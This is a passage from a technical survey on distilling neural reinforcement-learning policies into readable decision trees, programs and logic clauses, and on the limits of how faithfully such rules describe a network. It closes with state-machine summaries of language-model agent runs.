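On Atari Pong, with seven measurements as the state, VIPER produced a tree of 769 nodes that won every point, as the network did. DAgger without the weights needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. For a simulated running robot called HalfCheetah, the tree had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014 points, compared with the network's 4,189. Software can check trees of this size, but they are too large for people to follow.

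A 31-node tree extracted from a neural network played a simplified version of Pong perfectly in tests, but verification software found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moves back and forth and misses the ball. The network did not fail from that position, so the fault came from the extraction. Someone who read the tree as a description of the network would have wrongly attributed the fault to the network. Bastani and colleagues repaired the tree by adding one condition at the top, and the software then proved that the repaired tree never loses.

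Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, found that on the original Atari Pong, trees of a given size played about equally well with and without VIPER's weights. They suggest that the teacher's values may have been poorly estimated, or that the result may depend on whether the researcher limits a tree's depth or its number of leaves. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees are smaller than DAgger's but still don't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and performance, and optimises the tree directly instead.

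### Programs from a sketch

Verma and colleagues searched for programs instead of trees. In their framework, programmatically interpretable reinforcement learning, the researcher writes a *sketch*, a grammar that fixes the program's outline and leaves gaps. For the racing car, the sketch lets the program switch between PID controllers, which are standard in engineering and respond to the current error, its sum over recent readings, and its rate of change.

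The search starts with a program that roughly imitates the network. It then tries programs with a similar structure, tunes their numbers, and keeps the one whose actions are closest to the network's. As in DAgger, the comparison expands to include the situations that each new program encounters. The search ends when the reward stops rising. Without the sketch, or without the added situations, the search failed to find a program within twelve hours that could finish the race.

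On the easier of two training tracks, the program took 61.6 seconds per lap and the network 54.3. On the harder one, they took 2:39 and 1:50. But the program steered far more smoothly, and when Verma and colleagues tested both on four new tracks, the program finished on every track and the network crashed on every one. The result is excellent for a controller but a failure as a description of the network, because nobody could have predicted the network's crashes by reading the program. Verma and colleagues wanted the program with the highest reward and used the network only to guide the search.

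### Tree programs that people can edit

INTERPRETER (Kohler et al., 2024) turns a network into a short Python program of nested if-statements. It follows the same loop as VIPER, with two additions. It removes measurements that never change, leaving 54 of 172 in the submarine game Seaquest. It also lets the tree test the difference between two measurements, such as `Player.y - Ball.y`.

These differences matter because a tree needs many thresholds on single quantities to compare two of them accurately. Suppose the ball and the paddle are each equally likely to be at any height, and a tree divides both heights into ten equal bands. When the two are in different bands, the tree can identify which is higher. When they share a band, which happens 10 percent of the time, its answer is right only half the time, so its overall error is 5 percent. With B bands the error is 1/(2B), so halving it takes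 twice as many bands. A single test on the difference between the heights is always right. On the Atari games, even large trees without differences scored far below the networks.

With 64 nodes, the programs matched or beat their teachers on six of eight Atari games and matched them on HalfCheetah and a swimming robot. They failed on Tennis and on Walker2d and Hopper, two robots that have to keep their balance. Extraction took a few minutes.

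The program for Pong has six if-statements, one of which tests the height of the opponent's paddle. In normal play that height is almost perfectly correlated with the ball's, so a player can use either. In a modified game where the opponent stands still after returning the ball, the rule fails. Kohler and colleagues replaced `Enemy.y` with `Ball.y`, which fixed the problem without lowering the program's score in the normal game.

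The program alone can't establish that the network also used the opponent's position, because a tree learner can fit the data about equally well with either height. It is reasonable to suspect that it did, since earlier work found that many trained policies fail in the modified game. A researcher can settle the question by changing only the opponent's position in a recorded state and running the network again.

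In another test, INTERPRETER produced a program to imitate an expert's fertiliser schedule for maize, which prescribes 27, 35 and 54 units after 39, 45 and 80 days. The program chose the same action as the expert every time. It first checks whether `nitrogen - days_planting` is below −17.5. If `nitrogen` is the total applied so far, this works by coincidence, because the difference is −18 both when the second dose is due (27 − 45) and when the third is due (62 − 80). An agronomist approved the measurements that the program relies on, but a calendar with three entries would be much easier to follow. A program can match every one of the teacher's actions without recovering the rule behind them, even when that rule is simple.

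Kohler and colleagues also asked 19 machine learning practitioners to rate four kinds of policy for Pong. INTERPRETER's program received the highest ratings for explainability, interpretability and trust. But participants didn't have to read the policies carefully or predict any actions, so the ratings show which policy looked easiest to understand.

### Measuring readability without readers

User studies are expensive, so the same group looked for a substitute. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, start from *simulatability*, the ease with which a person could work through a policy's calculations by hand. They use two measurements in place of human readers:

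- The time a computer needs to choose one action stands for the effort of working out a single decision.
- The size of the program in bytes stands for the effort of reading all of it.

Both depend on how the program is written. In the 2024 paper, trees took 79 microseconds per action as plain Python and 236 inside a standard software library. Kohler and colleagues therefore first "unfold" every policy, rewriting it in plain Python as a sequence of simple operations without loops or matrix calculations. Without this step, policies of very different sizes got nearly the same score.

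They then trained about 40,000 student policies to imitate existing networks. The students were linear formulas, trees with single thresholds, trees with differences, and very small neural networks. Trees were simpler than networks when measured by time per action, because each decision follows only one path through the tree. When measured by program size, however, a small network could be simpler than a tree with as many parameters.

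No form of student was best in every environment. A small network gave the best trade-off between simplicity and reward in LunarLander, where the player lands a spacecraft, and a tree did in Pong. In Seaquest, no student reached the score that counted as solving the game. The number of measurements in the state best predicted how simple a good student could be.

The Seaquest result can be reconciled with the 2024 paper, in which small programs performed about as well as their teachers on most Atari games. That paper scored each program relative to its own teacher, while the benchmark used a fixed threshold of 2,000 points, so a program could match a weak teacher and still miss the threshold.

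The two measurements count operations, but people find some operations much easier than others. The fertiliser program would score very well on both, since it is short and uses only subtractions and comparisons. The benchmark also reports only returns, so it measures how well simple students play but not how closely they imitate their teachers.

### Rules as a logic program

In a paper from July 2026, Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *From Black Box to Executable Logic*, turns networks into programs in Prolog, a language in which a program consists of logical clauses. Each clause has conditions and an action, and the first clause whose conditions hold determines what the agent does. Order therefore matters, unlike in a DNF formula. One clause reads

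`act(S, move(D)) :- dir_to(S, key, D)`

which means "in state S, move in direction D if D leads to the key". Because D is a variable, one clause covers all four directions.

The main test is KeyDoor, a small grid with two rooms. The agent has to fetch a key, open a door, and reach a goal on the other side. It earns 1 point at the goal and loses 0.01 per step. There are 16,944 reachable states, few enough to ask the network about every one of them. The method has three stages:

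1. *Extract.* Record the network's most probable action in every state.
2. *Induce.* Build clauses one at a time, each with up to three conditions. A good clause covers many of the states that are still unexplained and predicts the right action in most of them.
3. *Expand.* Try adding, reordering or deleting clauses, and keep a change only if it raises the return by a minimum amount. The program calculates the return exactly by solving a system of linear equations, so luck plays no part.

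Garrido-Merchán applied this to 15 fully trained networks and 15 whose training had stopped early. For the fully trained networks, six clauses were enough to reach the best possible return, 0.8122, without any changes in the third stage. For the networks stopped early, the first two stages gave programs with a typical return of 0.60. After at most two changes, 14 of these 15 programs were optimal and the other was very close, although the abstract claims that every run reached the optimum.

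A language model could also propose the changes. Claude examined three of the weak programs and found that one condition left agents without a key stuck next to the door. It proposed four changes, and all four passed the test of return. Each program became optimal after one or two changes, whereas the automatic search had needed between 57 and 98 evaluations. Every proposal has to pass the same test, so a bad suggestion would have done no harm.

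### What decides the form of the rule

A second grid game, DoorKey, compares forms of rule more directly. Garrido-Merchán fitted all the students on an 8×8 grid and then ran them on other sizes. Two trees used the coordinates of the objects, and two used the same kind of relations as the Prolog program, such as the direction of the shortest path to the key. The table shows the typical return over 15 networks, with VIPER trees as the example of each kind:

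| | 6×6 | 8×8 | 16×16 | Typical size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolog clauses with relations | 0.947 | 0.950 | 0.988 | 9 clauses |
| Tree with relations | 0.947 | 0.969 | 0.979 | 14 leaves |
| Tree with coordinates | 0 | 0.505 | 0 | 387 leaves |
| Network | 0.950 | 0.966 | 0.978 | 12,038 parameters |

The difference came from the vocabulary available to each method. A decision tree did as well as a logic program when it had the same predicates. A test on a fixed coordinate, such as "the agent's column is at least 5", means something different on a larger grid.

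However, much of the skill is in those predicates. The handwritten navigation predicate runs a complete search for the shortest path around the walls, so the clauses describe which object the network heads for, but not how it gets there. The proxies for simulatability also have a weakness here. "Walk towards the key" would score badly because it becomes a long search when unfolded into plain Python, although a person can do it at a glance.

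Relations don't help in tasks like CartPole, where the state consists of four physical quantities and the agent pushes a cart to keep a pole upright. The Prolog program for such a task is just a list of threshold tests. A program with nine clauses agreed with the network in about 90 percent of states but scored only about 210 of a possible 500 points. One with 34 clauses scored 473, close to the network's 490. Averaged over all sizes, the Prolog programs scored almost 80 points less than ordinary decision trees.

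The paper's version of VIPER weights each state by the gap between the network's two highest action scores, because these networks don't estimate the values that the original weighting uses. The comparison shows that trees suit CartPole better than ordered clauses, but it provides little evidence about the original weighting.

LunarLander, with eight measurements, was harder still. Programs fitted only to the network's own rollouts crashed the lander at every size, even as their agreement with the network rose. DAgger raised the return to 155 at the largest size, about 300 clauses. The network's return was 221. Agreement with the network stayed at about 78 percent.

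These results suggest matching the form of the rules to the task. If the task has objects whose number or position can change, relational predicates are worth the work of writing them. If it has a few physical quantities, a tree is a sensible first choice, with tests on the difference between two measurements where the policy compares them. If the right action depends on how an error develops over time, a program that uses earlier readings, such as a PID controller, may be shorter than any tree. It is still worth trying several forms on the same network, which takes little compute compared with training it.

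### Pruning extracted trees

Instead of searching for a small tree, Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, start with a large one and cut it down. They extract trees with up to 1,024 leaves by INTERPRETER's method and compare three ways of shortening them. The first limits the tree's depth. The second stops splitting where one action already dominates. The third, which worked best in most environments, uses the tree's behaviour:

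1. Run the tree and count how often it visits each node.
2. Remove a batch of the least visited nodes.
3. Run the shorter tree. If the return has fallen too far, undo the removal, split the batch in half, and try each half separately.
4. Merge neighbouring leaves that give the same action, and start again.

One limit caps how much return each step can lose, and another caps the loss over the whole process. Suppose the original tree earns 200 points, each step may lose at most 5 percent of that, and the final tree must keep at least 70 percent. Each step can then lose up to 10 points, but the return may never drop below 140.

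In the version of LunarLander with continuous controls, the return did not fall steadily as the tree shrank:

| Leaves | Return |
|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 |
| 126 | 163.5 |
| 117 | 149.0 |
| 32 | 206.4 |
| 31 | 168.2 |

The tree with 32 leaves is easier to read than the one with 126 and scored higher. But the spread between episodes is around 100 points or more at every size, so the best score among many trees is partly due to luck. A fair estimate requires running the chosen tree again on new episodes, as Kohler and colleagues did in their benchmark.

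Removing rarely visited nodes suits a controller better than a description, because the deleted nodes say what the network does in unusual situations.

### Comparing the results

The table collects results from all these methods. A dash means the paper gives no figure. "Before" and "after" refer to the changes in the third stage of the Prolog method, for networks whose training had stopped early.

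| Work | Task | Rule | Agreement | Return: rule | Return: teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues | Pong | Tree, 769 nodes | – | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Bastani and colleagues | HalfCheetah | Tree, 9,757 nodes | – | 4,014 | 4,189 |
| Verma and colleagues | Car racing, easier track | Short program | – | 115.3 per step | 118.4 per step |
| Kohler and colleagues, 2024 | Pong | Program, 6 if-statements | – | 15.5 | – |
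| Kohler and colleagues, 2025 | Pong | Small tree | – | Above the threshold of 14 | – |
| Garrido-Merchán | CartPole | 9 clauses | 90% | 210 | 490 |
| Garrido-Merchán | CartPole | About 120 clauses | Over 95% | 480 | 490 |
| Garrido-Merchán | DoorKey, 8×8 | 9 clauses | 91% | 0.950 | 0.966 |
| Garrido-Merchán | KeyDoor, before | Clause list | 71% | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Garrido-Merchán | KeyDoor, after | Clause list | 69% | 0.81 | 0.24 |
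| Ringer and Tokic | HalfCheetah | Tree, up to 1,024 leaves | – | 5,023 | 8,898 |
| Ringer and Tokic | LunarLander, continuous | Tree, 32 leaves | – | 206 | 262 |

Returns can't be compared across tasks, and sometimes not even within one. In HalfCheetah, VIPER's tree achieved 96 percent of its teacher's return, while Ringer and Tokic's tree achieved only 56 percent. But Ringer and Tokic's tree scored a thousand points higher, because its teacher's return was more than twice that of VIPER's teacher. Comparing trees by the share of their teacher's return therefore favours those with weaker teachers.

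Tree and list sizes are measured in different units. A tree with 32 leaves has 63 nodes, but a reader follows only one path through it. The ninth clause in a list applies only if the first eight do not, so a reader has to check those as well. Short lists can also contain redundant clauses. One of the published DoorKey programs has a clause for opening the door when the agent faces it and carries the key, followed directly by a clause for opening the door whenever the agent faces it. The first clause could be removed without changing what the program does.

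The biggest gap is in the agreement column. Only Garrido-Merchán gives figures for how often the rule and the network choose the same action.

### Better controllers, worse descriptions

The KeyDoor results show how the two aims can conflict. Let D be the set of states in which the rule and the teacher choose different actions. Then

J(teacher) − J(rule) = 1/(1 − γ) · Σ d(s) · A(s), summed over the states s in D

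where d(s) is the share of time the teacher spends in s, with later steps counting less, and A(s) is what the agent would gain by taking the teacher's action once and following the rule afterwards. If the two never disagree in states that the teacher visits, the sum is empty and the returns are equal. So a rule that earns more than its teacher has to be wrong about the teacher somewhere.

The identity also shows that the number of disagreements is a poor guide to their effect on return. For the fully trained networks, the rule disagreed with the teacher about 5 percent of the time. A worst-case bound based on that rate alone allows a difference in return of about 990 points, although the maximum return in the game is 1. The actual difference was 0.073 in the rule's favour, or about 0.015 per disagreement, which is roughly the return lost by wasting one step.

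For the networks whose training had stopped early, the changes in the third stage raised the typical return from 0.60 to 0.81 and the disagreement rate from 29.2 to 31.5 percent. The increase in disagreement looks small because the rate gives little weight to states that the teacher rarely visits. But the edited programs always reach the goal, while the networks reach it only about 70 percent of the time when they take their most probable actions. Someone who read an edited program as a description of its network would expect the network never to fail.

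Even the unedited program describes a policy that nobody would use, because the extraction imitates the networks as they behave when they always take the most probable action. They earn about 0.24 this way, compared with about 0.71 when they sample actions from their probabilities, probably because a policy without randomness can get stuck repeating the same useless move. Human-Interpret has a similar problem when it converts its fitted policies.

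Some edits make the extracted rules both a better controller and a better description of the network. The test that Bastani and colleagues added to their Pong tree probably did, because it removed a failure that the network didn't have. To tell whether an edit is of this kind, a researcher can query the teacher in the states it affects. If the teacher's actions already match the edited rule, the edit corrects an extraction error; otherwise, it corrects the teacher. In KeyDoor, this check would show whether the undertrained networks also got stranded next to the door, in which case the condition that Claude removed described them accurately.

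Some edits are meant to make the extracted program do what people want, rather than to raise its return or describe the network more accurately. According to the Seaquest manual, players should rescue divers, but the game's reward doesn't count rescues, and the trained network ignored them. Kohler and colleagues added one line to the extracted program that sends the submarine up once it has a diver on board. The share of cases with at least one rescue rose from 18.6 to 98.5 percent. Both versions are worth keeping, clearly labeled, because the original shows what the network failed to learn and the edited one does what people wanted.

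### Extraction or direct learning

Someone who wants a readable controller could also train logical rules to act as the policy from the start, instead of having them imitate a teacher. Neural Logic Reinforcement Learning (NLRL), by Zhengyao Jiang and Shan Luo (2019), gives each candidate rule a weight and adjusts the weights by reinforcement learning. NUDGE, by Quentin Delfosse and colleagues (2023), uses a trained network to find promising rules and then learns weights for them.

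This removes the problem of agreement, because the rules are themselves the policy. Training can also find strategies that suit the available predicates, whereas an extracted rule has to imitate a network that may rely on distinctions the predicates can't express. A reader still has to take the weights into account, because when several rules apply at once and favor different actions, their text alone doesn't show which action will be taken.

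The main disadvantage is that the researcher must choose the vocabulary before training, and a gap in it limits how well the policy can play. In Kohler and colleagues' Pong comparison, NUDGE came second to INTERPRETER for readability but played worse. With extraction, a researcher can try several vocabularies on the same network, and each attempt takes minutes and needs no new training run.

Orfanos and Lelis (2023), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks*, train a small ReLU network with standard methods and then translate it into a program. Each unit in such a network is either off or passes on a weighted sum of its inputs. For any set of units that are on, the network reduces to a linear formula, so a decision tree that tests each unit in turn can reproduce the network. On several control problems, the resulting programs were at least competitive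 with those from teacher-guided searches and often much better. The program stays short only if the network is small.

For a new controller, direct learning or translation is therefore the natural first choice when a good vocabulary exists, and extraction followed by edits is a reasonable fallback. For a network already in use, training a logical policy would only produce a second policy, so anyone who needs to know how the existing network behaves has to extract the rule from it.

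## Where short rules fail to describe a complex policy

A short rule may describe a policy badly because the search missed a better rule or because the sample left out important situations. More computation can help with both problems. If no short rule in the language fits, or if the policy depends on something that the predicates don't measure, more computation can't help, and the researcher has to change the language, use a longer rule, or accept the errors.

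### Policies with no short formula

Suppose a policy looks at 11 yes-or-no features and acts when at least six of them hold. As a weighted sum, this is

x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₁ ≥ 6

In DNF, the same policy needs one conjunction for every group of six features, and there are 11!/(6! · 5!) = 462 such groups. No DNF formula for this policy can use fewer conjunctions. If exactly six features hold in a state, some conjunction must accept that state, and it must test for all six features, because otherwise it would also accept a state with only five. That conjunction rejects every state in which a different six hold, so each group needs its own. AI-Interpret's limit for the planning puzzle was five predicates, which is too few for even one of these conjunctions.

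Short rules can only approximate this policy. If all combinations of features are equally likely, a single feature agrees with the policy on about 62 percent of inputs. It decides the outcome when the other ten features split evenly, which happens in 252 of 1,024 cases, and agrees half the time in the rest, which gives 0.246 + 0.754/2 = 0.623. The formula (x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₃ AND x₄) reaches 69 percent. No DNF formula with five or fewer predicates does better, so a longer search within that limit would not help. Even a rule of unlimited length reaches at most 75 percent if it uses only five of the features.

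With 21 features and a threshold of 11, the exact DNF formula (an OR of ANDs) has 352,716 conjunctions. Ryan O'Donnell and Karl Wimmer proved in 2007 that even if the formula is allowed any fixed error rate below 50 percent, a DNF for "at least half of n features hold" needs a length exponential in √n. *Bounds on the Size of Small Depth Circuits for Approximating Majority* (Amano, 2009) shows that the exponent falls from √n to the fourth root of n if the formula may be an OR of ANDs of ORs. Giving intermediate concepts their own names, as library learners do, can therefore make some rules much shorter.

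Negated predicates can matter too, even when every feature counts only in favour of acting. They never shorten an exact formula for such a policy, but *A Duality Between Depth-Three Formulas and Approximation by Depth-Two* (2017) describes a case where they shorten an approximate one. The formulas there are ANDs of ORs, rather than the ORs of ANDs used in DNF. A length proportional to n is enough when negations are allowed, but the formula needs a length of at least n² without them.

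All these results give every combination of features equal weight, but the combinations rarely occur equally often in a policy's rollouts. If the 11 features all indicate the same underlying fact, and each is right 90 percent of the time, then a single feature agrees with the policy in about 90 percent of states.

The 6-of-11 policy is easy to state in English because English has words for counting. Adding a predicate for "at least six hold" reduces the formula to that predicate alone. But a neural network's weights are seldom all equal, so a researcher would have to know the right weighted sum before adding it to the vocabulary.

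### When shallow trees are enough

Which policies can a shallow decision tree approximate at all? Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, answer this for yes-or-no decisions. They start with a concept c, which here is the set of states where the policy acts, and a family H of simple tests. For a distribution P over states and an error rate ε, they ask how deep a tree of tests from H must be to disagree with c with probability at most ε. Exactly one of three cases holds:

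- *Not approximable.* For some distribution and some error rate, no finite tree is accurate enough.
- *Approximable but not interpretable.* An accurate tree always exists, but no limit on its depth that depends only on ε holds for every distribution.
- *Uniformly interpretable.* One fixed depth is enough for every distribution and every error rate.

In the last case, the depth stays fixed only if the tests come from a family with finite VC dimension, such as thresholds or straight lines. For richer families, the depth may grow with the logarithm of 1/ε.

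A disk in the plane can fall into any of the three cases. If the tests measure only the horizontal position, no tree can separate a point inside the disk from one directly above it. If the tests can use any straight line, a polygon can approximate the disk as closely as desired, but it needs more sides as the data get closer to the disk's edge, and no fixed number is enough for all data. If no data fall within a margin around the disk, a single polygon whose boundary lies within that margin makes no errors. Eight sides are enough for a margin of 10 percent of the radius, and 23 are enough for 1 percent.

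Whether a short rule can describe a policy also depends on the vocabulary. In an example adapted from the paper, a policy acts whenever any object is present, but the language can only test for objects by name. Half the time there is no object, and the rest of the time there is one of n equally likely objects. To get the error down to 10 percent, a tree has to test for 80 percent of the objects, so no fixed depth works for every n. If the language had a predicate for "some object is present", a single test would be enough.

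Bressan and colleagues also prove that if, under every distribution, some tree of depth d beats a coin flip by a fixed margin, then trees of a single fixed depth can reach any desired accuracy. For any finite sample of states, a result from game theory guarantees a mixture of depth-d trees whose majority vote is right about every state. A fixed number r of trees drawn from the mixture gives the same majority, and stacking them produces one tree of depth r · d. Neither r nor d depends on the desired accuracy.

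A tree of bounded depth can still be far too large to read. Eleven tests are always enough to determine the 6-of-11 policy's action, so the policy falls in the theorem's most favourable case, yet its smallest exact tree has 924 leaves. Any policy with finitely many states also falls in that case, as long as the tests can tell apart the states that need different actions. The theorem distinguishes bounded from unbounded depth, but it doesn't establish whether a tree is readable or how long it takes to find.

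### Continuous measurements and movements

Threshold tests on continuous measurements cut the state space into boxes. If the boundary between two actions is slanted, as in the comparison of ball and paddle heights in Pong, the boxes can only approximate it with a staircase. With B intervals per measurement, the lowest possible disagreement between the rules and the policy shrinks in proportion to 1/B. Garrido-Merchán proves that with d measurements, such a boundary passes through roughly B^(d−1) boxes. Halving the disagreement therefore doubles the number of boundary boxes for two measurements, but multiplies it by 8 for four and by 128 for eight.

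This is a worst case, and a list that covers only the states the policy reaches can be much shorter. But the pattern matches the results in the previous section, where rules came much closer to the network in CartPole, which has four measurements, than in LunarLander, which has eight. If the boundary is flat, one test on a weighted sum of the measurements would replace the whole staircase, but a curved boundary needs several such tests.

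More computation produces larger trees, which may be more accurate but are harder to read. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) fits trees to 100,000 state-action pairs with 50 features each. The trees have about 1,800 leaves per agent at depth 15 and about 4,200 at depth 20. A person could follow one decision through 15 tests but could not keep the whole policy in mind.

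Continuous actions add a separate problem, because each leaf in an ordinary tree gives one fixed action. The simulated walking robot Walker2d has six motors. Three settings per motor make 3⁶ = 729 combinations, and four make 4,096, so a tree with 1,024 leaves can't cover every combination of four settings. In Ringer and Tokic's experiments, a tree of that size scored 1,815 points on Walker2d, while the teacher policy it imitated scored 3,917. On a swimming robot with two motors, the tree and the teacher both scored 355. Ringer and Tokic think the limit on leaves probably caused the gap on Walker2d, although walking also requires balance, so small errors do more harm.

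### Memory

A thermostat turns the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21. In between, it leaves the heating as it is. If the room warms and cools at the same speed, the heating is on half the time at every temperature in this range. A rule that tests only the current temperature is then right about half the time, no matter how many thresholds it has. With one more predicate, the rule is exact:

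`below_19 or (heating_on and not(above_21))`

The same kind of gap kept Human-Interpret from describing players who stop after two 24s in a row. A researcher can look for such gaps in the rollouts of any deterministic policy by checking whether it takes different actions in two states with identical descriptions. If it does, the policy must depend on something the descriptions leave out, such as what happened earlier.

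*Programmatic Imitation Learning from Unlabeled and Noisy Demonstrations* (Xin, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) makes the previous action an input to every rule. In one of its driving tasks, where a car has to stop at each stop sign, the learned program has separate conditions for switching from accelerating to holding speed and from holding speed to braking.

The number of cases grows quickly when rules remember more than one step this way. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) studies repeated games of rock-paper-scissors, where each round has nine possible pairs of moves. One of the paper's comparison models keeps separate values for each of the 81 possible two-round histories. A third round would make 729. The paper's own programs instead carry an internal state from round to round, such as a running estimate of what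 the opponent tends to do. This is much shorter, but the reader has to follow how the state changes over time, which a list of conditions on the current situation doesn't require.

### Randomness that matters

No opponent can predict a rock-paper-scissors player who chooses each move with probability 1/3. With this experiment's payoffs (3 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss), that player averages 2/3 of a point per round against any opponent. A deterministic player earns −1 per round once the opponent has worked out the rule. A formula that accepts all three moves describes the random player, because the rule-induced policy chooses uniformly among the moves the formula accepts, but it can't describe a player who plays rock half the time and the other moves a quarter of the time each.

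Randomness can also make up for missing information. An agent might start at either end of a row of three cells, with the goal in the middle, and be unable to tell the two ends apart. If it always moves right, it reaches the goal in one step from the left cell and never from the right cell. If it flips a coin at each step, it needs two steps on average from either side. An agent following a rule extracted from the policy's most probable action would get stuck half the time. Garrido-Merchán's undertrained networks probably got stuck in a similar way.

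Randomness in the policy also limits prediction. If a policy chooses one action with probability 0.6 and another with 0.4, no rule can predict its next action correctly more than 60 percent of the time, however much data the researcher collects.

Randomly sampled actions can make fitting harder because the same state may appear with different labels. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), the training data contain three such actions for each state of a power grid. A decision tree with 100 leaves agreed with the network's most probable action in 78.3 percent of test states, compared with 63.3 percent for a forest of 100 much larger trees. The paper suggests that the small tree picked out the dominant actions while the forest blurred the inconsistent labels.

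Rules can include probabilities. In the programs by Xin and colleagues, a condition such as "close to the speed limit" becomes true with a probability that rises smoothly as the car approaches the limit. Two fitted numbers determine where the probability rises and how sharply. The programs matched the demonstrations with 95 percent accuracy, 19 percent higher than the next best method. But most of the demonstrations came from programs that the researchers had written by hand, so they already knew that a short description existed. The result shows that the method can recover a short description despite noise, but it doesn't show that a large neural policy has one.

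### Symbols read from images

When a policy acts on images, a detector has to turn the pixels into predicates, and its mistakes can cause a rule to give the wrong output. Suppose a rule joins five predicates with AND, and the detector reads each correctly 95 percent of the time, independently of the others. When all five hold, the rule accepts the action only 0.95⁵ ≈ 77 percent of the time. The results of the benchmark by Kohler and colleagues don't include this source of error, because the students receive the objects in Atari games from an object-centric version of the games rather than from pixels.

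Better detectors would reduce such mistakes, but even with perfect detectors, a rule could still describe the network incorrectly. Suppose a driving network brakes for stop signs but misses signs partly covered by stickers. The rule "brake if there is a stop sign within 30 metres" matches the network's behaviour at every clean sign. With a perfect detector, the rule also predicts braking at the covered signs, where the network drives on. The vocabulary would need a predicate for stickers to capture this difference, and designers are unlikely to add one before seeing the failure.

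### The same behaviour from different mechanisms

Even a rule that matches every action may misdescribe how the policy works. Consider two programs for the increasing-variance puzzle. Both open hidden end nodes in random order, but they decide differently when to stop:

- Program A checks whether a 48 is showing.
- Program B calculates how much the next end node would raise the highest value found so far, on average, and stops if this is less than the fee.

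Program B's calculation gives these results:

| Highest end node so far | Average gain from another | Decision at a fee of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| −48 | 48 | continue |
| −24 | 30 | continue |
| 24 | 6 | continue |
| 48 | 0 | stop |

The two programs behave identically in every possible round at the current fee, so no number of rollouts at that fee can distinguish them. The opening rule perfectly describes what both programs do, but it describes how only A works. If the fee rises to 7, B stops at a 24 and A continues. Someone who used the rule to explain B would not expect this change.

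Changing the fee narrows the possibilities but doesn't settle which program the policy uses, because a third program could produce the same behavior by storing a list of stopping values for each fee. If the policy is a neural network, a researcher can also examine its internal activity. One method is to train a *probe*, a small model that predicts a quantity, such as the average gain, from that activity. A successful probe shows that the activity contains information about that quantity, but not that the network uses it.

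To test that, the researcher has to intervene. With a 24 showing, they could overwrite the internal value of 6 with 0 and change nothing else. If the network now stops, the value affects its decision, as in B. If it carries on, it probably decides some other way, although it might store a second copy of the value elsewhere. Interventions can mislead too, since they may put the network into an internal state that never occurs naturally.

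*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) applies this standard to driving models that write out their reasoning before they act. If someone changes the written decision from "lane keeping" to "turn right", the car's planned path has to turn right too. Otherwise the text accompanies the action without causing it. The paper notes that checking this requires controlled interventions. An extracted rule is harder to test because it is not part of the network, so the researcher first has to find internal quantities that correspond to its predicates.

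### Is an unfaithful explanation worth having?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, Cynthia Rudin (2019) objects to the whole approach of extracting readable explanations from black box models. If an explanation matched the original model everywhere, it could replace the model. Otherwise, it is wrong about the model in some cases, and the person relying on it can't tell which. Rudin therefore recommends using readable models from the start when decisions seriously affect people, and disputes the common belief that this must reduce accuracy.

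The objection is strongest for individual decisions. Someone who asks why a model turned them down needs an explanation that is right in their case, and 90 percent average agreement doesn't guarantee that. The objection also applies to the power-grid tree, because an operator who used the tree to predict the network's next action would be wrong about one time in five.

An approximate rule with a stated error rate can still be useful. The first test in the power-grid tree is which of two connection points a particular element uses. An engineer can check whether it makes sense for the policy to depend on that, even if the rest of the tree is imprecise. A rule can also run alongside the policy and raise an alarm whenever the two disagree. At 99 percent agreement, this gives one alarm per hundred decisions, which people might be able to investigate, but at 78 percent it gives 22, which they would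 soon ignore.

This reply works only if the stated error rate covers the situations that matter. Suppose emergencies make up 2 percent of all states, and the rule is wrong in all of them and right everywhere else. The rule agrees with the network in 98 percent of states, but it is useless for learning what the network does in an emergency. A researcher should report agreement separately for each important kind of situation, along with examples of the disagreements. Rudin's advice is still better when a readable model performs well enough, but it doesn't help an auditor who has to assess a network already in use.

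### Robot models and language-model agents

The largest policies in current use combine most of these difficulties. A *diffusion policy* generates a robot's movements by starting from random numbers and refining them step by step. A *vision-language-action model* turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Both usually produce continuous actions from pixels, and a diffusion policy is also random by design. No published work from 2025 or 2026 appears to extract symbolic rules from either kind and report how closely the rules match the policy. The driving study comes closest, but it examines text that the model produces.

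Researchers have made more progress with language-model agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools such as a search function or a code editor. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, summarise recorded runs as *finite-state machines*, diagrams of states with arrows for the possible next steps. Their method has three steps:

1. Reduce each message in a run to a label, such as the name of the tool the agent called.
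2. Create one state for each label, and draw an arrow from one to another if the second ever directly follows the first.
3. Delete every arrow that occurs only once in the data, unless it is the only way out of its state.

On twelve public datasets, the machines had between 7 and 43 states, and each took less than a second to build. They had a matching arrow for nearly every step in held-out runs. Cho and colleagues call the share of matched steps *replay fitness*, and it corresponds to the half of agreement that checks the policy against the rule. If a state has five outgoing arrows, a step along any of them counts as a match. The machines still rejected at least 99.9 percent of runs with shuffled steps in the datasets tested. Knowing the last label removes 51 to 68 percent of the uncertainty about the next one, measured as entropy, which leaves a third to a half unexplained.

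The states also limit what the machines can express. If an agent searches, edits, searches again and then runs its code, both searches lead to the same state, so the machine can't represent a rule such as "run the code only after the second search". The machine also records which tool the agent used but not what the agent did with it, so it can't distinguish a harmless edit from a destructive one.

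One machine, built from the runs of four language models on customer-service tasks, fitted each model perfectly. Cho and colleagues take this as evidence that the tools and instructions around a model shape the pattern of steps more than the model does. But the machine's arrows came from the runs of all four models, so its good fit to each is partly a result of how it was built. The perfect fit also means that the machine describes what the four models have in common and can't be used to tell them apart.

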